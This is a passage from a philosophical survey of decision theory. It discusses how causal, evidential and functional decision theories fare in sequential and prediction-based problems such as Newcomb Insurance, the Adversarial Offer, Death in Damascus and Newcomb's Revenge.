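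An EDT agent who can bind herself avoids both losses by committing to take one box before she sees the money and to bet on the Yankees before the first announcement. Binding doesn't help a CDT agent if Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast before she is born, because no commitment of hers could influence it. Meacham concludes that, under the principle, only CDT would still face the objection that its followers end up poorer.

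A causal decision theorist might answer with the case of an agent who has known from the start of her life what both boxes contain. If she follows evidential decision theory, she takes both boxes and usually ends up poor, however well she can bind herself. Meacham replies that the complaint applies only to people who expect in advance that one-boxers will be richer and then take two boxes anyway. This agent never expected that, because she always knew the boxes' contents.

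Ahmed and Price object in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) that the betting case is subtly incoherent. The predictor's accuracy certainly depends on how bettors respond to the announcements. Someone who backed the Red Sox when told she would win, and the Yankees when told she would lose, would make either announcement false whenever the Yankees won, so Meacham bars such people from betting.

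Ahmed also argues that we should judge a choice by what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she makes it. A bettor who hears that she will win can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, answers that this standard already assumes EDT. He thinks all such arguments beg the question, because they depend on when two people count as facing the same choice. Ahmed groups people by their information, while Schwarz groups them by every relevant fact outside their control, including what is in the opaque box. Two-boxers do better on Schwarz's grouping, but he admits that he has no neutral justification for it either. If he is right, the Binding Principle can't settle the argument about riches, since it specifies which losses to excuse but not which people to compare.

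The principle also seems to excuse too much. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, imagine that kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. He is sure that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

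In one version, one light is bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice. When he sees red, his credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.87 if he does, because a payment in the first round might be the only reason the light is red. If he cares enough about the difference, EDT recommends paying. But before the first light, his chance of torture is one half whether or not he is disposed to pay, so an EDT agent who could bind himself at that point would bind himself not to pay. By the Binding Principle, EDT's advice to pay wouldn't count against it, even though paying gets John nothing except less alarming news.

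### Death in Damascus and the random coin

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with an older defense of CDT. In Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death, whose predictions are highly reliable, has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Once the man settles on either city, he has reason to think Death is there, so CDT favors the other.

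This instability may be harmless if he has to choose only once, since he still goes to one of the cities. It does more harm in Reed Richter's version, where the man starts halfway between the cities and chooses step by step. Either city is an hour away, night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He walks toward one city until he becomes more confident that Death is there, then turns back, and repeats this until he has just enough time to reach the nearer one. He can know beforehand that he will spend four extra hours thirsty in the desert. An agent who could bind himself would pick a city and walk to it, so under the Binding Principle this case would not count against CDT either.

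Some causal decision theorists have defended the theory by letting the man toss a coin that Death can't foresee. A choice that leaves the outcome to a chance device is called a *mixed act*, and the instability tends to disappear when mixed acts are available. A principle parallel to the Binding Principle would then excuse any bad result that befalls only people who can't randomize.

Meacham finds this implausible. Most of us don't carry suitable devices, and we want to know what to do without them. Adding the coin also changes the problem. Instead of two options, the man now has infinitely many, one for every probability of going to Aleppo. His chance of survival rises from almost zero to 50%, because Death can predict everything about him except how the coin lands. Having such a coin would be good, but that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to people without one, just as the benefits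 of omniscience don't excuse bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

Meacham makes the same objection to appeals to binding. He argues that if CDT leads Eve to disaster, it isn't excused because she would have done well in a different situation, with more options. A defender could adopt a weaker principle, which excuses a bad result only if no decision rule could avoid it without binding. Meacham accepts that principle but says it doesn't protect CDT, because other rules would keep Eve in the Garden without binding.

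Schwarz agrees that the two defenses are alike but draws the opposite lesson. He has argued that ideally rational agents need a capacity for randomizing, and he has some sympathy for the same view of binding. This may be right about ideal agents, but an Eve who lacks the capacity can't use it to decide what to do. Meacham's objection to the principle seems sound, but a causal decision theorist can deny that CDT gives Eve bad advice without relying on the principle, and the story of the advisers is an argument for that denial.

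### Rules that recommend themselves

In 1982 Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision rule for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, so we can ask whether a rule recommends its own use. To answer this, Meacham defines a *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to every combination of credences, utilities and available options. Relative to given credences and utilities, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

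Failing this test is not always a fault. The agent who will forget that a coin landed heads and the one who will come to care only about money have reason now to prefer that their later selves not follow the rule. They object only to the inputs they expect it to use, which are faulty credences in the first case and utilities they don't share in the second. Meacham adds the case of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. EDT recommends staying at home, yet it ranks "go and don't drink" above every strategy of staying at home, because it ranks each strategy on the assumption that she will stick to it.

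To set these excuses aside, Meacham considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, keep their utilities, and follow their decision rule with a negligible chance of lapsing. Eve meets all three conditions. By CDT's standards, following CDT is worth −9 to her, while taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping is worth almost 1. CDT therefore fails to recommend itself, and none of the excuses applies. EDT fails in the same way in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If Eve could rewrite her decision rule before the first offer, CDT would recommend adding a stopping point. It would similarly recommend that an agent who expects to face predictors turn itself into Son of CDT.

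Both theories would pass the test if we considered only agents who can bind themselves, so someone who accepts the Binding Principle can disregard the failure. Anyone who rejects the principle needs another reply. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that Eve only ever makes a choice about one piece, never between comprehensive strategies, and that CDT's advice about that piece is best whatever she does about the rest.

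### Cohesive decision theory

To show that a rule can spare Eve without binding her, Meacham constructs *cohesive decision theory*. Isaacs and Levinstein describe it roughly as doing whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to at the beginning of your life. The agent gives each comprehensive strategy CS the value

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, ic stands for her initial credences, and iu stands for her initial utilities. The colon stands for either the evidential or the causal reading of "if", so the theory comes in both versions. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. As in updateless choice, she uses what she has learned only to determine which part of the strategy applies. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan to do this.

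Applied to the apple, the theory assigns stopping after *n* pieces a value of 1 − 1/2ⁿ. No strategy is best, so the theory permits any whose value is close enough to 1. Meacham notes that this permits Eve to stop at some point but doesn't require it. This seems to be a serious weakness, because she can eat the whole apple even though each of her acts belongs to some permitted strategy. At the twenty-first piece, she may refuse by following the strategy of taking twenty, or accept by following the strategy of taking twenty-one. She has the same choice at every later piece, so she can keep switching to a longer strategy. The theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can forbid this if she has already settled on a stopping point, because they give weight to the plan she actually made.

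The formula uses initial credences and utilities, which an agent may no longer remember. A second version therefore uses only her present state of mind:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

In the second version, the agent uses her current utilities, u, and averages over the initial credences she thinks she might have had, weighting each by her current credence, cr, that it was hers. If she used to value everyone's happiness and now values only money, she should keep promoting happiness under the first version but pursue money under the second.

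Meacham finds it arbitrary to rely on a person's initial credences, meaning those she happened to have first. He prefers to use her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. A third version uses a single set of objective ur-priors to rank strategies that specify what every possible agent does. This could coordinate different people's choices as well as one person's choices over time. Eve's advisers could then keep her in the Garden, provided they all settled on the same stopping point.

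Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He replies that if by "reasonable" they mean maximizing expected utility by current credences, they are assuming that his theory is false. If they are asking why we should believe the theory, he answers that we should believe it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. That is fair, but it makes the case for the theory depend entirely on intuitions about examples, and in some examples those intuitions go against it.

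Meacham mentions that the evidential versions recommend leaving $1,000 behind when the agent can see the million, and that all versions recommend that the alcoholic go to the bar, even though she believes she will probably drink there. Standard EDT also ranks the strategy of going and staying sober highest, but it doesn't recommend acting on that ranking.

He concludes that cohesive theories, along with those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, look more attractive once we reject the Binding Principle. He thinks cohesive theories avoid the complaint about riches, though the causal version would still seem to recommend taking both boxes when the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth. He also allows that some form of standard decision theory may be the most plausible rule overall, in which case he thinks we should accept it but count Eve's expulsion against it.

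## Bets against a predictor in two stages

Eve had infinitely many choices to make, but when a predictor is involved, two choices are enough for CDT to lead an agent step by step through a plan that she knows pays less than another. Arif Ahmed described such a case in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which defends EDT.

### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed was answering a common argument for two-boxing, that whatever is in the opaque box, a one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* states the principle he finds behind it: an option is irrational if the agent knows it makes her worse off than some alternative she can identify. Ahmed thinks anyone who accepts this for single choices must also accept that a sequence of choices is irrational if the agent knows that another available sequence would have left her better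 off. CDT violates this principle for sequences in his Newcomb Insurance case.

The first stage is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it was wrong. She knows from the start that she will face both choices.

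| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser works backward from the bet. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. By the second stage the agent knows how many boxes she took, and she is 90% confident that the predictor foresaw her choice. Betting that the predictor was right is worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = $15, and betting that it was wrong is worth −$15. She therefore bets that it was right, whatever she did in the first stage. The same holds for any accuracy above 75%.

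In the first stage she foresees this bet, so she compares only the two plans that include it. If p is her credence that the predictor expected one box, taking one box is worth 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75, and taking two is worth 25. CDT recommends one box if p is above one half and two boxes if p is below.

Either way, she follows a plan that another plan dominates, meaning the other pays more whatever the predictor expected. In both columns, "two boxes, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "one box, bet right", and "one box, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "two boxes, bet right".

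CDT would never recommend either of the dominated plans if she chose among all four at once. It would recommend "two boxes, bet wrong" if p were above one half and "one box, bet wrong" if p were below. When she chooses a whole plan, she treats the prediction as fixed, does the opposite of what she thinks the predictor expected, and bets that the predictor was wrong. But once she has made her choice of boxes, she knows what she did, and this is good evidence about the prediction, so she bets that the predictor was right.

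Between the stages, the agent learns only what she has just done. She wants the largest total payoff throughout, and she could never influence the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, CDT's advice changed because she lost that influence at noon. Here, the only change is which of her own acts she is choosing. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, explains why this matters in such cases. While considering an option, a CDT agent ignores what it indicates about things it doesn't cause, but she uses the same evidence in later decisions. He concludes that CDT is wrong to give agents a special perspective on their own acts, from which they disregard correlations that any observer can see.

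EDT also recommends a dominated plan here. With a 90% accurate predictor, the expected value under EDT is $105 for "one box, bet right" and −$5 for "two boxes, bet wrong". Ahmed accepts this because he wants to take away causal decision theorists' complaint that a one-boxer could have done better.

### Two choices or one

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz agrees that CDT can violate the principle about sequences, but he denies that this undermines the principle about single choices. He says we accept the single-choice principle because an agent should make the most of her present situation, and she never controls both choices at once.

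Suppose she is about to take one box and will then bet that the prediction was right. She expects $125, and she can see that taking two boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would pay $175. But changing only her choice of boxes would get her $25, and changing only her bet would get her $75. To gain the extra $50 she would have to change both, and by the time she can change her bet she has already taken the box. Schwarz compares her with two people who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither of whom could have brought about mutual cooperation alone.

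On this view, the table of four plans misdescribes her situation because it treats her two acts as a single choice. It would be accurate if she had to pick her boxes and place her bet at the same time. CDT's advice therefore depends on whether she makes the two choices together or one after the other, even if her beliefs about the world and her desires are the same in both cases. Schwarz admits that this looks strange but thinks the difference in control justifies it.

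He also denies that her preferences reverse. Before the first stage she knows that she will take one box, so she already thinks that betting against the prediction would cost her money. She would prefer to both take two boxes and bet against the prediction, and she still prefers that combination after taking one box.

This is a good answer to Ahmed's inference from single choices to sequences. The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is less convincing, because the prisoners want different things, while the agent wants the same total payoff at both stages. Schwarz recognizes this and says one might have expected plans and acts to agree here. To explain why they don't, he looks at how the agent's beliefs about the prediction change while she decides.

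### Making up one's mind

The calculations above held p fixed, but an agent who leans toward taking one box has reason to think that the predictor expected one box. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* distinguishes two ways this can affect a decision. In a *self-frustrating* decision, whichever option the agent chooses, she knows that the other would have been better. The man in Death in Damascus faces such a decision. In a *self-reinforcing* decision, whichever option she chooses, she knows that it is better than the other.

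The choice between the two "bet wrong" plans is self-frustrating. If the agent leans toward "two boxes, bet wrong", she comes to think that the predictor expected two boxes, in which case that plan would lose $25 and "one box, bet wrong" would pay $75. If she then leans toward one box, "two boxes, bet wrong" looks better again. If she will instead bet on the predictor at the second stage, her first-stage choice is self-reinforcing, because leaning toward either option makes it look better.

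Deliberation is in equilibrium when the agent's opinion about what she will do gives her no reason to change it. Every act she thinks she might perform looks at least as good as any other, given what that opinion implies about the prediction. If she is almost certain that the predictor is right, the first stage has three equilibria. She can be set on taking one box and expect $125, be set on taking two and expect $25, or be evenly split between the two options and expect $75.

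When she chooses among whole plans, the only equilibrium leaves her evenly undecided between two of them, and she again expects $75. They are the two "bet wrong" plans if the predictor can foresee her indecision but not what she will end up doing, and the two "bet right" plans if it can foresee both.

Whether her acts fit her plan therefore depends on which first-stage equilibrium she should reach. If she should remain undecided, she does step by step what she would have done in choosing a plan. Schwarz says some accounts of how deliberation unfolds might support this. If any equilibrium is acceptable, her initial hunch about the prediction may determine which one she reaches, as in Ahmed's analysis. Schwarz favors the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff, so he recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, which is not what she would have planned.

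Theories that evaluate equilibria in this way have a drawback. Gallow calls a theory stable if its advice doesn't vary with how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. He proves that, given minimal assumptions, every stable theory violates a causal form of the Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, if two options are equally good when some event doesn't happen, and neither affects whether it happens, the agent can compare them by supposing that the event happens.

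### When choosing a plan makes things worse

In most of the earlier cases, the agent would have gained by binding herself early enough. But Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb Insurance in which being able to choose a plan leaves her poorer. In the first stage, she can also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor infallibly predicts whether she will toss the coin, but not how it will land.

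If she chooses a whole plan, the only one she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong. She has an even chance of finding $100 in the box, and the plan is worth $75 on average. If she makes the choices one at a time and follows Schwarz's version of CDT, she takes one box, bets that the prediction was right, and gets $125.

The agent does better with less control because the predictor responds to how she will decide. If she controls both choices, she can't settle on taking one box, since she would then prefer to take two and bet against the predictor. The predictor knows this, so she is less likely to find the box full. If the contents of the box are held fixed, having more control doesn't hurt her. When the box is full, the coin plan and the step-by-step choices are both worth $125. When it is empty, the coin plan is worth $25 and the step-by-step choices are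 worth −$75. So an agent offered the power to bind her later choice should not use it, even though each extra option would be useful if it didn't affect what is in the box.

A plan may stop being acceptable even after the agent has begun to carry it out. In an example from Schwarz, she may press two buttons, one after the other. If the predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for doing anything else. If it expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only plan in equilibrium is to press both. If she planned to press only the first, she would get $12 for doing so, but she would then prefer to press neither and get $15. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes an equilibrium. Stopping pays $12 instead of $10, so under Schwarz's version of CDT she should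 stop. Under a more permissive version, which accepts any equilibrium, she may also press the second button as planned.

### Could anyone stage the game?

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Newcomb Insurance is impossible without fantastic technology. He thinks ordinary Newcomb problems are possible, because a predictor could beat chance using statistical patterns in how different kinds of people choose. Few people would waver over an ordinary Newcomb problem, since leaning toward two boxes doesn't weaken the case for taking two. In Newcomb Insurance, many people would keep changing their minds as they tried to choose the best plan.

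Neal imagines a display showing the number of boxes the agent will take and a button that changes it. A bell rings about ten minutes before the number becomes final, but she can't tell exactly when that will happen. If she presses the button every time the other plan looks better, her final choice may be effectively random. She then has no good reason to believe that the predictor was more than 75% accurate in foreseeing it, as the case requires. Neal accepts that a predictor could succeed by simulating her thoughts. He argues that in that case CDT and EDT both reach a sensible decision, and that choosing a plan and choosing in stages no longer conflict.

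This is a serious problem for agents who try to choose among plans. It is less clearly a problem for an agent who works backward from the bet, because the more she leans toward taking either number of boxes, the better that choice looks. Neal agrees that working backward seems stable, but he doubts that a first impression should determine what a careful person does.

### A seller who fills the boxes you won't buy

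In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent gets less money than a one-boxer, but she doesn't lose any that she already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case, the *Adversarial Offer*, in which a CDT agent loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is 75% accurate, and the buyer cannot randomize his choice.

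Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3. He pays $1 for a box worth 75 cents on average, so he should expect to lose 25 cents. EDT recommends buying nothing.

Under CDT, he evaluates each box using his credences about the prediction before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy the first or second box, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

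The seller doesn't have to be very accurate. If she predicts which box he will buy with 60% accuracy, she can put in any amount between $2 and $2.50 and still expect a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a CDT agent could be this predictable, because most people are somewhat predictable even when others can exploit them for it, as in rock-paper-scissors, and because anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

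### A fee to avoid the offer

The buyer sometimes makes money from a single Adversarial Offer. To make a loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add another choice before the offer. If that choice came afterward, with the seller charging a small fee to take back a box the buyer regretted buying, the buyer could foresee this and not buy the box.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday the buyer can pay her 20 cents not to offer him the boxes. If he refuses, he faces the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay the fee, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

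On Monday the buyer knows that he will purchase a box if he gets the chance. Like any observer, he thinks it will probably be the one the seller expected him to buy, so he expects to lose 25 cents on average from Tuesday's offer. Under CDT, he should therefore pay 20 cents to avoid it. He loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both the fee and the boxes. A series of bets or trades that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

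The fee therefore serves a different purpose from the lock in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer pays it on Monday, after the prediction, only to keep himself from buying a box on Tuesday. If the seller instead offered him a free commitment to buy nothing, and no other commitment, he would accept, because 0 is better than −25 cents. But if he could commit for free to buying either box or neither, CDT would recommend committing to a box, for the same reason it recommends buying one on Tuesday. He treats buying a box as evidence about the prediction when he merely expects to buy one, but not when he is choosing whether to.

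Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that dynamic inconsistency can be harmless if an event between the two choices explains it, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, so they find the inconsistency much harder to excuse. Schwarz could reply that Tuesday brings a relevant change, since the buyer now controls the purchase. This reply raises the question of whether the buyer should therefore disregard what his purchase indicates. Ahmed and Schwarz disagree about the same question in Newcomb Insurance.

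Paying the fee can be reasonable for someone who expects to buy a box, as Schwarz agrees in *More troublesome sequential choices*. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who used EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would use CDT on Tuesday. If there is a mistake, it is Tuesday's purchase, and Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying.

Other causal decision theorists might question what a guaranteed loss proves. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are themselves Dutch books. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He thinks one can find cases favoring either theory in almost any pair. So a poor result in a single case can't settle the dispute, but defenders of CDT still need to explain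 why the buyer should spend money he knew he could keep.

### Credences and coins

Schwarz argues that Oesterheld and Conitzer use the wrong credences, because they assume that the buyer evaluates the boxes by what he believed before deliberating. Schwarz thinks an option must have the highest expected utility *at the time of choice*, when the buyer knows what he is choosing. By that standard he can't rationally choose either box. If he settles on the first, he becomes confident that it is empty and the second is full. Nor can he settle on buying nothing, because he would then think that both boxes were probably full. In the usual terminology, none of his three options is *ratifiable*.

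According to Schwarz, he should instead remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he has at least an even chance of buying a full box and should expect to gain at least 50 cents. He then has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing. But if the seller can foresee how it will end, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he takes seriously the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options.

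Under this reply, CDT no longer recommends buying, but in the harder case it makes no recommendation. If the buyer will end up with a box anyway, through some process that the seller can foresee, he still loses money on average. Schwarz can say that CDT did not license the purchase, but the buyer would have done better with a theory that recommended keeping his dollar.

If the buyer had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, tossing it to choose between the boxes would be ratifiable and profitable. But ordinary CDT never ranks tossing the coin strictly above buying the better-looking box, and if the two are tied, an extra cent in the first box may be enough to tip the choice toward buying that box. The seller can also punish randomizing by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if she sees him use a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar if he bought a box, so CDT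 recommends against tossing, and the original argument for buying a box applies again.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might do better with imprecise credences. He could consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by its worst expected value. That value may be −25 cents for each box and is 0 for buying nothing, so he declines to buy and has no reason to pay on Monday. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every distribution. This keeps the main argument for two-boxing, but he no longer assigns each option a single expected value.

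### Letting the plan decide

Another remedy is for the buyer to act as if precommitted to the plan that CDT favors in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this *policy-CDT*. On Monday, the buyer compares paying the fee, buying the first box, buying the second and buying nothing. Buying nothing is always 20 cents better than paying it, so he never pays the fee, and the Dutch book fails.

He may still lose money if he evaluates the plans on Monday, when the prediction is already fixed and at least one box again looks worth 50 cents more than its price. He then refuses to pay the fee, buys that box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, which is more than the fee. Policy-CDT recommends buying nothing only if he evaluates the plans from a time when his plan could still influence the prediction.

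Choosing that time is difficult. One proposal is to use a moment just before the first decision in the problem. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Policy-CDT evaluates her plans from before Thursday's decision, when they could still influence the scan, and tells her to take one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and policy-CDT would tell her to take two. A causal decision theorist is unlikely to accept that deciding whether to eat a peppermint changes how many boxes she should take.

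Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a similar problem about who makes the decisions. Suppose the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and decision theory, decides on Monday whether to pay the fee from their joint account. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays. It is unclear whether policy-CDT should treat the couple's choices as parts of one plan, although they lose the money in the same way.

### Paying to swap

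Schwarz considers another of Gallow's cases more troubling than the Adversarial Offer. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor forecast both choices in advance. It put nothing in the box it expected her to end up with, $100 in the next, and an invoice for $100 in the one after that.

Suppose she takes A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If it expected her to swap, A contains the bill and B is empty. In either case B is worth $100 more than A, so swapping leaves her $40 better off after the fee. Under CDT she should therefore swap, and the same reasoning applies if she took B or C. If the predictor is infallible, she pays the $60 fee for an empty box. An EDT agent keeps her first box and loses nothing.

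Schwarz's answer to the Adversarial Offer doesn't work here, because swapping remains the better choice however confident the agent is that she will swap. She also knows that she could have avoided the fee by taking her final box first, but then she would have paid to swap it for the next one.

Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to separate people who bring about a collective loss. Schwarz disagrees because both selves want the same total payoff, and people with a shared goal don't face that kind of conflict. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. The predictor leaves the first box empty for an agent who will keep it and puts a bill for $100 in it for one who will swap, so the CDT agent loses $60 to avoid a $100 loss that the EDT agent never faced. The value of a lock against swapping supports his comparison. The lock would be worth $60 to the CDT agent before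 the prediction but −$40 afterwards, because it would then leave her holding the bill.

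## Newcomb's Revenge and the choice of an earlier standpoint

A lock against swapping boxes helps only an agent who expects an offer to swap. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has no warning, and once the boxes are in front of her, CDT gives her no reason to bind herself. She could adopt a general rule in advance, such as taking one box in every problem of this kind, in case a predictor ever examines her. Whether CDT recommends the rule depends on how everyone who can detect it would respond.

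### A demon who rewards two-boxers

Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding. He grants that people disposed to one-box are likely to do better in Newcomb's problem, but argues that the disposition matters in other cases too. In a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*, the agent may again take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000, but the demon has tried to predict what she would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take both boxes there, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take only one.

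Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, since taking only one would forgo $1,000 and gain nothing. A commenter asked whether a committed agent could therefore bind herself to one box in the ordinary problem and two in Revenge. She could, Schwarz replied, but she would still find the opaque box empty, because the demon responds to what she would do in the other problem. With perfect prediction, the payoffs are:

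| Commitment for the ordinary problem | Payoff in the ordinary problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

By our own calculation, the one-box commitment gains $999,000 if the agent meets the ordinary problem and loses $1,000,000 if she meets Revenge, so it pays only if the ordinary problem is more than about 1.001 times as likely as Revenge. Even if both predictors are right only 60% of the time, that threshold rises only to about 1.005. CDT's advice about becoming a one-boxer therefore depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. It recommends the commitment if she thinks ordinary predictors are even slightly more common, and advises against it if she thinks the two kinds are equally common.

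Schwarz thinks that neither case is more far-fetched than the other, and that without more information about the world we can't say which disposition would serve us better. Carlsmith has a similar worry about arguments from self-modification. If a powerful being paid millions to people who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false. He suggests that such arguments need either to show an advantage across many situations or to consider only problems we think are fair, and defenders of one-boxing have tried both.

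### How often trust pays

One commenter on Schwarz's post, citing an essay by Nate Soares, argued that we face something like the ordinary Newcomb problem all the time. Other people judge our character when deciding whether to make themselves vulnerable to us or give us power. We do best if we are trustworthy, which means forgoing some money we could take, and demons who punish people for this are rare.

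If that is right, the ordinary problem is well above the threshold of 1.001. Schwarz's demon has some real counterparts, such as a criminal gang that recruits only people who would cheat a stranger, but most of us deal with lenders and employers more often than with such gangs.

Schwarz replied that the argument may rely on too simple a picture of what people want. Real people care about the other person, their own integrity and their reputation. Where they do, CDT already recommends honoring the trust, as it does for a hitchhiker who values her word at more than $1,000. Many everyday cases also leave time to influence the other person causally. A job candidate whose manner reveals her character can work on her habits before the interview, and CDT counts the effect on the interviewer as a reason to do so. The commenter has therefore given a CDT agent a good reason to become trustworthy, but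 no reason to act as if she were trustworthy when she hasn't become so.

### Fair problems

The other defense is part of Yudkowsky and Soares's larger argument, in *Functional Decision Theory*, that agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT), one of the logical decision theories, do better overall than those who follow CDT or EDT.

They imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then a version of the smoking case, with a lesion in place of the gene, in which smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer $1,000,000. A CDT agent two-boxes and smokes, while an EDT agent one-boxes and abstains. An FDT agent one-boxes because the predictor has modeled her decision, and smokes because the lesion involves no such model. If all three are equally likely to have the lesion and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent averages $979,000 more than the CDT agent and $1,000 more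 than the EDT agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares find another failure in Death in Damascus. Suppose someone offers the doomed man, for $1, a coin whose outcome Death can't predict. He values survival at $1,000,000, and choosing his city by the coin would give him an even chance of it. If he follows CDT, he declines, even though he knows that Death will be waiting in whichever city he picks himself. He evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of his choice, so at least one city seems to offer him an even chance for free.

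Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no theory does best in every problem. One of their examples, essentially the same as Newcomb's Revenge, is a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to agents who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

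The definition separates Schwarz's two cases, though he sees no difference in fairness between them because each demon gives a million dollars to agents it believes have a certain disposition. In the ordinary problem, an agent can get the million by predictably taking one of the boxes in front of her. In Revenge, no choice she could make between the boxes, however predictable, would have led the demon to fill the opaque one. A causal decision theorist will say that both dispositions belong to the past by the time she chooses. That may be a reason to take both boxes each time, but the cases still differ in whether a predictable choice between the boxes can get her the million.

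The separation depends, however, on where one problem ends and the next begins. Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent will play the ordinary game or Revenge, and she learns all the rules before the toss. The outcome depends only on her behavior in this combined game, so the game is fair. One-boxing in the ordinary game averages $500,500 over the two possible tosses, while two-boxing in both games averages $501,000. An FDT agent who chooses a policy for the whole game will therefore take both boxes even if the coin selects the ordinary game, where FDT would otherwise recommend one-boxing. She does no worse than a CDT agent, so the claim about fair problems still holds.

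This game joins two problems, but so does counterfactual mugging, where the predictor's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Anyone who objects that the game is artificial, but accepts heads and tails as parts of one fair problem, needs to explain why an agent's possible meetings with two different demons are not parts of one problem too.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge another difficulty, a game that punishes any player who does the same as a copy of Fiona, their name for an FDT agent. The payoff depends only on what the player does, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare her result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for doing the same as a copy of himself, but they have no general method for finding the matching game. Until someone supplies such a method, the claim that FDT does best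 in fair problems rests partly on intuitions about which problems are fair.

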